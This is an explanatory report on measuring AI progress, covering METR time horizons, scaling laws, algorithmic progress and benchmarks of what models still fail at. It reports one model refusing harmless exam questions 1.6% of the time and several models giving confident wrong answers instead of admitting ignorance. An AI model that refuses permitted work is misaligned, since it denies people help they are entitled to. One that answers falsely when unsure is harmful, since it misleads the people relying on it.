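The curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so cover the same distance on METR's chart.

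To test whether the bent curve was better, they fitted it to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. It beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but the methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

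Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score that doesn't have to be converted into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's chart, the two were surprisingly almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's published horizons follow the models' ability more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. By drawing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR had in effect plotted ability and labelled it in minutes. The chart is therefore useful for following progress, because its shape doesn't come from the assumption about time, but the minutes are less reliable if taken literally.

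The result holds only for tasks of up to about 30 hours, the longest that METR then had. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the same line, and there could be another flat stretch beyond it. If so, models could go from week-long to month-long tasks while improving very little. A steep stretch would instead make large improvements look small. METR's November estimates extend beyond 30 hours.

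### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of a time horizon also depends on how accurately people were timed on the tasks. METR treats these human times as exactly known. In November, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about them (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026).

METR averages the times of successful attempts only. It leaves out people who gave up, ran out of time or submitted a wrong answer, although many of them would have needed longer than those who succeeded. Taking the failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The engineers also varied widely in speed. If the ones METR recruited were faster or slower than usual by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours could then be anything from 2.3 to 12 hours, even before accounting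 for other sources of uncertainty.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If METR's engineers were all twice as fast as ordinary ones, a one-hour horizon should be two hours and a four-hour horizon should be eight, but the two would still be two doublings apart.

An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out like this. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers, which can't be checked with METR's public data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

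### Order, pace and size

Claims about which model is ahead are the most reliable, and Epoch AI's new method can attach a probability to them. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The second comparison is close to a toss-up because the two models are near each other on the scale, but the order of models a year apart is hardly ever in doubt.

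Claims about the pace of progress are roughly reliable for tasks like those in the tests. Changing the tasks moved METR's doubling time by a fifth, and new assumptions about human times moved it by less than a tenth. Both shifts are small compared with the slowdown or speed-up that people argue about, which is a factor of two or more. But the method doesn't work in every field. Nguyen and Fithian point to studies of video understanding and of a broad range of paid work, in which the time a person needs was a poor guide to whether an AI system would succeed. In those fields, a time horizon and its doubling time have little meaning.

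Records of real work also suggest a slower pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, so the two differed in growth as well as length. The comparison depends heavily on converting one scale into another, and the companies' tasks were messier than METR's. It is still a strong reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any job.

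Claims about the size of an advance are the weakest, and one of them now matters in practice. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. In an investigation inside the company, METR found that capabilities, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI, improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before.

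"Twice as fast" compares two distances on the index, so the factor depends on the shape of the curve that sets them. The true factor is below two if a point near the top of the scale represents less improvement than a point lower down, and above two if it represents more. The index alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's investigators had other evidence, including most of what they found most informative, but the public version of their report omits it.

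## Did scaling up simple methods cause the gains?

A popular explanation of the progress since 2012 is that a few simple, general methods kept improving as developers gave them more compute and data. Researchers adopted these methods mostly because they worked, and still have little theory of why they work so well. The weaker form of this explanation is that methods able to use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. The stronger form is that developers could have got most of the gains by scaling up much the same methods.

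The weaker claim fits most of the seven cases. The stronger claim fits the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it fits the language models released since 2023 poorly and AlphaFold 2 even less well.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for the weaker claim. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. Sutton argues that this happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a method that could use a thousand times more of it will eventually have that much available.

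Deep Blue won at chess through massive search, while most researchers in the field were trying to capture how people understand the game. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a speech recognition contest. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks, training data and chips, and was no less important than before. For example, the designers of convolutional networks built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more training. AlexNet supports this argument, since no one in 2012 could have trained its first layer without reusing each filter across the picture.

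Brooks also objected that people can learn many things from just a few examples each, that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that chips were improving more slowly than before.

Later events support some of these objections more than others. With enough data, Vision Transformers worked without convolution, as Sutton would have expected. Computing power kept growing even though chips improved more slowly, because companies bought many more of them. According to Mantell and Stewart, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. But this spending also confirms that a university department can't afford the largest training runs.

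Sutton and Brooks partly disagree about what counts as a general method. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few ideas still built into modern vision networks, while Brooks treats it as a large piece of human knowledge.

### A power law for loss

Scaling laws gave the stronger claim its best evidence. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), researchers trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between a larger network and more training, the loss followed a power law:

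loss = constant / compute^0.05

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The relationship held while compute increased by a factor of about 100 million.

The shape of the network made little difference. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggested that developers could predictably improve a language model by making it larger, without first finding a better design.

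Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make their model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Two years later, a DeepMind team found that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

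loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many different words could follow "I bought a". The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens.

The constants below come from a corrected fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For a billion parameters, Nᵃ is about 1,350, so the size term is 482/1,350 = 0.36. Each row of the table has ten times the compute of the row above, with N and D each growing by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

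| Training compute, FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.29 |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.24 and the second by 0.16, because each removes about a third of the remaining loss above E.

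Hoffmann and colleagues tested the even split by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used the same compute, but had four times as many parameters and trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. Since both models used the same compute, the gain came from a better method of dividing it between parameters and text.

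The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on results that made short training runs look worse than they should have. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as training proceeds, and the last small adjustments lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and estimated how a shorter run would do from the loss partway through. The adjustments were still large at that point, so the estimated loss was too high.

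The Chinchilla study had its own mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of its results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and found that the published constants didn't fit them. Those constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team had used 20. One of the lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants made the fit worse. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. For the billion-parameter model in the table, the old constants before rounding also give a loss of 2.53, so the mistake mainly affected advice about how to use more compute. Many developers now go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

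A formula that fits past runs won't necessarily predict larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller DeepMind runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were poor, and the errors grew as the difference in compute increased. But in 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

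Theory also does not explain the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a result for two-layer networks would put the exponent for size at 0.5, but they measured about 0.34 in transformers.

### Smooth loss and sudden jumps

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks can rise abruptly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the version with 175 billion solved about 80%. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities found only in larger models.

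The scoring rule alone can produce a jump like this. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
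| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a long answer counts as correct only if every token is right, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 80% hardly seems to improve. Between 80% and 99%, it goes from failing most questions to answering most of them correctly.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most reported jumps are artefacts of this kind. More than 92% of the jumps on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved gradually with size. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

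But all-or-nothing scoring often matches what people need. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Some jumps also remain when answers get partial credit. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother measures, models did no better than guessing on some tests until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

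Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the sharpest jumps, but a smoother score doesn't show when a model will become good enough to use. Developers can forecast loss much better than they can forecast which tasks a model with that loss can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve.

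### Forty million times AlexNet's compute

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Passing one photograph through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations, training on it takes roughly three times as many, and the training run covered 1.2 million photographs 90 times. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half a million times as much as AlexNet. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 million times as much as AlexNet. Training compute therefore grew about fivefold a year on average from AlexNet to GPT-4.

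Better chips account for only a small part of this increase. Nvidia's A100, a common chip for training models in the early 2020s, has a peak speed about 200 times that of each of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet. Most of the remaining factor of 200,000 came from using thousands of chips for months instead of two for less than a week. Much of the growth therefore came because companies were willing to spend more, whereas Sutton's argument is about computation getting cheaper.

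The growth may have slowed since then, at least at one leading company. Kaplan reports that some Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outsiders have usually overestimated their compute. Those models used less than five times the compute estimated for GPT-4. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have grown more than a hundredfold by the middle of 2026.

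### The same result with less compute

Algorithmic progress means changes in method that let a system reach the same performance with less compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it for image recognition in 2020. They found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster over the same period, so for the 2010s this measure supports the stronger claim about scaling.

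Language models have improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which compounds to more than 200-fold in three years. To get this estimate, Epoch AI combines its index of capabilities with outside figures for how much compute each model used. It then statistically divides the growth in capability between extra compute and everything else, which it counts as better software. If compute also grows fivefold a year, it contributes about as much as better software.

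*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the sixfold figure, describes it as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. One of those estimates, from 2024, was about threefold. The sixfold result depends on the outside figures for compute. If these overstate the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, as Kaplan's remark suggests they might, the true gain from better methods is more than sixfold.

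*catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate, but it measures how quickly later developers can match an existing model. One commenter objects that the result depends heavily on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with much less compute is easy, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

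The price of using models has also fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Cheaper chips and cheaper ways of running a finished model also lower the price, so it isn't a measure of algorithmic progress in training. But the fall does show that much of what once needed the largest models can soon be done by smaller ones.

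### Methods that pay off only at scale

Dividing the credit between compute and methods assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this assumption in 2025. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the rest, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

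Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of text network that reads one word at a time, with transformers. A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage is small in small models and very large in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain once they accounted for this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their study, also lists the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data as an important change.

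*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a new network design makes a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ FLOP 4 times as efficient. If a company adopts the design and then scales up, the extra efficiency depends on both the design and the compute, so it can't be attributed entirely to either.

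The problem is serious over a decade but probably small from one year to the next. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much compute as in 2025. Its old methods would have needed about 3.3 times more compute to match the new model. At the 2025 scale, the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, so the 3.3 figure would only slightly overstate the company's progress.

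The finding partly supports the stronger claim and partly weakens it. Much of the transformer's benefit would never have appeared without scaling, but developers who had kept scaling up LSTMs would have gained much less from the same spending.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with little change in loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same set of code, which it had held out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents these losses as a measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to the stronger claim. He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, a simpler and less interpretable process.

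Yet Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Models improved greatly over those years, and GPT-5 already scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

Lorica (2026) gives a cleaner comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. (Epoch AI's older calculation put o3 at 144, which still leaves a large gap.) Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute and can be scaled up like any other stage of training. This gain counts against the stronger claim, because the method changed, but not against the weaker one. A model that tries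 many solutions and learns from the successful ones is doing the kind of learning Sutton recommended.

Since February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Pretraining is therefore contributing heavily to the gains again. The loss curve alone doesn't show whether larger training runs or better methods caused the change.

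The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI says the held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for longer tokens, which are harder to predict, the curve would understate the improvement after GPT-4. That wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, since both came after the change.

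Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study that helped establish scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, now emphasise methods. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. McCandlish also attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test new methods.

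Reinforcement learning may also explain why progress sped up at different times at different companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI accounted for most of this acceleration. Anthropic's progress also sped up by a factor of about two, but only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist suggests that it may have been the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had seen earlier. Both could have contributed, and the public scores can't separate their effects.

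### What each of the seven cases owes to scale

The table lists the main contributions in each case, with proteins and the weather on separate rows.

| Case | Compute | Data | Method | Built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Two graphics cards for AlexNet, far more later | 1.2 million labelled photographs, then larger collections | Dropout, skip connections, transformers | Convolution, at first |
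| Pictures and video | Larger networks, such as Parti's | Pictures and clips with captions | GANs, then diffusion and transformers | Little |
| Go and chess | 5,064 TPUs to train AlphaZero | Human games at first, then self-play | Tree search guided by a network | The rules and a perfect simulator |
| Video games | Up to 45,000 years of play | The games, later also text | Extra reward for exploring, then general language models | Rewards for intermediate steps in some games |
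| Language | GPT-3 over 100 times as large as GPT-2 | Much of the public internet | Transformers, human feedback, reinforcement learning | Very little |
| Proteins | 11 days on 128 TPU cores for AlphaFold 2 | About 170,000 structures and billions of sequences | Attention, training on its own predictions | Evolution and geometry |
| Weather | Far less than for large language models | Decades of reanalysis | Networks on a mesh, then diffusion | Physics, through the reanalysis |
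| Mathematics | Large language models, with long reasoning | Problems, papers and formal proofs | Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | Proof checkers, and expert guidance in some cases |

GPT-3 and Parti clearly support the claim that scaling caused the gains. In each case, the developers enlarged much the same design, and the larger models could do things the smaller ones couldn't. These comparisons are close to controlled experiments. But both systems used the transformer, which was only a few years old, so they show what scaling can do once someone has found a method that scales well.

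Tree search is harder to classify. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computation, and DeepMind removed more built-in knowledge from each new program. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a far smaller search, and enlarging Deep Blue's search by any feasible amount would not have solved Go. AlphaZero also relied on a perfect simulator, which is very valuable built-in knowledge.

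AlphaFold 2 is the strongest counterexample. Its main training run took at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of GPT-3's compute, and that assumes all its chips ran at full speed for the whole 11 days. Its advantage over its rivals came mainly from the knowledge of biology and geometry built into its design. A defender of Sutton could reply that such knowledge always helps in the short run, and that AlphaFold 3 already uses less of it, since its diffusion model places atoms directly instead of assembling rigid pieces. That may prove right, but scale still wasn't the main cause of the jump in 2020.

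The supply of data probably explains much of the difference between these cases. Language models could train on more and more text, and AlphaZero could play as many games as its chips allowed. Protein researchers couldn't get more measured structures by buying chips, so they had to learn more from each one, and built-in knowledge helped them do that. In photo recognition, where more pictures were easy to find, outside data has recently raised scores more than new designs have.

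GraphCast supports Brooks's objection that human knowledge often moves into the data, since the reanalysis it learned from came partly from a physical model. Mathematics is becoming more like Go because a proof checker can mark any number of attempts without error, so developers can use more compute to give their systems more practice.

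## What AI systems still cannot do

AI systems have beaten so many tests that it is now hard to name a task they can't do, and "can't do" can mean several things. A system may fail a task every time or only sometimes. It may be able to describe a physical job but not carry it out. For some work, nobody knows how to score the result, so no test can show whether a system can do it.

### How long hard tests last

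*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined 60 language benchmarks to see which could still tell the best models apart. For each one, the researchers took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on the leaderboard and compared it with the random error they would expect in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth score) / expected error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The expected error depends on the two scores, s₁ and s₅, and on the number of questions, n:

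expected error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The expected error is √((0.074 + 0.09) / 100), or about 0.04. R is then about 0.5 and the index is 0.78. If the fifth-best model scored 80% instead, R would be about 2.5 and the index would drop to 0.002. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

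The "nearly half" figure depends on how the expected error is calculated, though. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but the researchers divided by its square root so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. In the example, dividing by n would shrink the expected error to 0.004, making the same two-point gap five times the error and the index practically zero. When the researchers tried dividing by n, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The index can also be high when the top models all do equally badly, so a saturated test isn't always one that models have mastered.

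About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference either, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. One of the study's examples is ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, but AI systems have since scored above 85% on its first two versions. Larger tests also had lower indexes, partly because having more questions reduces the expected error used in the formula.

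### Predictions about AI's limits

Experts have often named a limit that AI passed sooner than they expected.

| Year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later |
| 2004 | The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought it would be very hard to program a computer to turn left across oncoming traffic | Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010 |
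| January 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text would learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| February 2022 | The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Two AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025 |

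A list like this is a biased sample, because people retell the predictions that failed. Forecasts collected in advance are better evidence, and those for the MATH dataset also predicted much slower progress than occurred. Other forecasts have been too optimistic. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam expected a model to pass 50% slightly sooner than one did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a much larger error in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

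The people in these examples who underestimated AI were mostly making predictions about a single task with a clear result, such as winning a game. Simon and Hinton overestimated it when they made predictions about whole jobs. A radiologist reads scans, which neural networks do well, but also decides which scan to order and discusses the result with other doctors.

In 2022, Gary Marcus offered to bet that by 2029 AI would still fail at least three of five tasks: following a film, answering questions about a novel reliably, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

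AI systems have come closest on the last task. In October 2026 they formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of some 15,000 pages. They can also write long programs, but the best score on FrontierCode is 49.1%, so they do not yet reliably write bug-free code. No robot can cook in whatever kitchen it is put in. The film and novel tasks are harder to judge, since current models discuss both fluently and Marcus did not specify how reliable they must be. The bet has three years left, and either side could still win.

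### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Most benchmarks measure how hard a question a model can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how reliably models answer easy ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

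Researchers at Google started from embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. For each one, they wrote variants with the same logic but different names, order or layout. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three answered correctly. After a further check for ambiguity, 544 questions were left, in 136 families of four. About 58% include a picture.

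Each model then answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that it would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For a single question with c correct answers out of six,

chance that four attempts are all right = (ways to choose 4 of the c correct answers) / (ways to choose 4 of all 6)

If five of a model's six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four picked at random are all correct is one in three, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain only correct answers. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so a model that is perfect on three questions and gets five out of six on the fourth scores only 33%.

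| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People, on the original questions | 90.8% | not tested |

The results for single questions show that models lose points on the strict score for two different reasons. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is inconsistent. It answered 83.6% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts, but only 52.6% correctly all four times. GPT-6.2 Astra's figures are 97.9% and 97.5%, so its results barely vary between attempts, but it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong every time. It answered at least one question correctly in every family of closely related questions, so its failures come from particular pictures or wordings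 rather than whole types of task.

Models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three.

Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. In 8% of wrong answers, the tested model answered a more familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort cut its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

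Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were all harmless. Without those refusals, its strict score would have been 67.4%.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat people by 7 points on a single attempt, and the human score of 90.8% is inflated because the researchers had already removed the questions people most often got wrong. People weren't tested on giving 16 correct answers in a row. If their mistakes were scattered at random, they would have a 21% chance of doing so (0.908¹⁶), though the real chance is probably higher because mistakes cluster. The same assumption gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 70% chance, but its measured score was 92.4%.

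People and models make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people but among the hardest for models. An office that replaced a person with a model might therefore see fewer errors overall, but they would be ones its staff don't expect or routinely check for.

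The questions are also unrepresentative by design, since some model had already answered each one incorrectly. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, which must be less often than this. Failure rates are also falling quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, failed the strict test on 16.6% of families, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, failed it on 7.6%.

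### Clocks and questions without an answer

In 2025, AI models were still far worse than people at reading analogue clocks. That year the researcher Alek Safar built ClockBench, a set of 180 analogue clocks in varied designs with four questions about each, such as what the time is and what it would be in another time zone. The best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%. Models that read the time correctly mostly got the arithmetic right too, so the difficulty was seeing where the hands pointed.

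By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 could read analog clocks with 50.6% accuracy, according to Stanford HAI. That is a large gain in well under a year, but still too unreliable to be useful. Later models may well do better. The best of them now get nearly all the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single attempt, and 44 of those questions are about arrows, pointers and similar marks, which is much like reading the hands of a clock.

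Admitting ignorance is a different sort of reliability. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model say that it doesn't know. The company's "hallucination rate" counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

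In November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time at its highest effort setting. In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate doesn't measure how often a model is wrong overall, because that also depends on how many answers it knows. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers, the same as a model that knows 20 and has a rate of 30%.

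Gemini 4 Argon hardly ever guesses, so guessing can't be an unavoidable flaw of language models and probably depends on how developers train them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary exams encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. If a wrong answer loses a point, as it does in the main index of AA-Omniscience, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The leading models' failure to decline questions when unsure is more a matter of habit than ability, and developers should be able to change it if they are willing to accept lower scores on tests that reward guesses.

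### Whole projects

Paid work combines many small tasks, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video editing, 3D modelling and data analysis. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

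In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete, and some files wouldn't open. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

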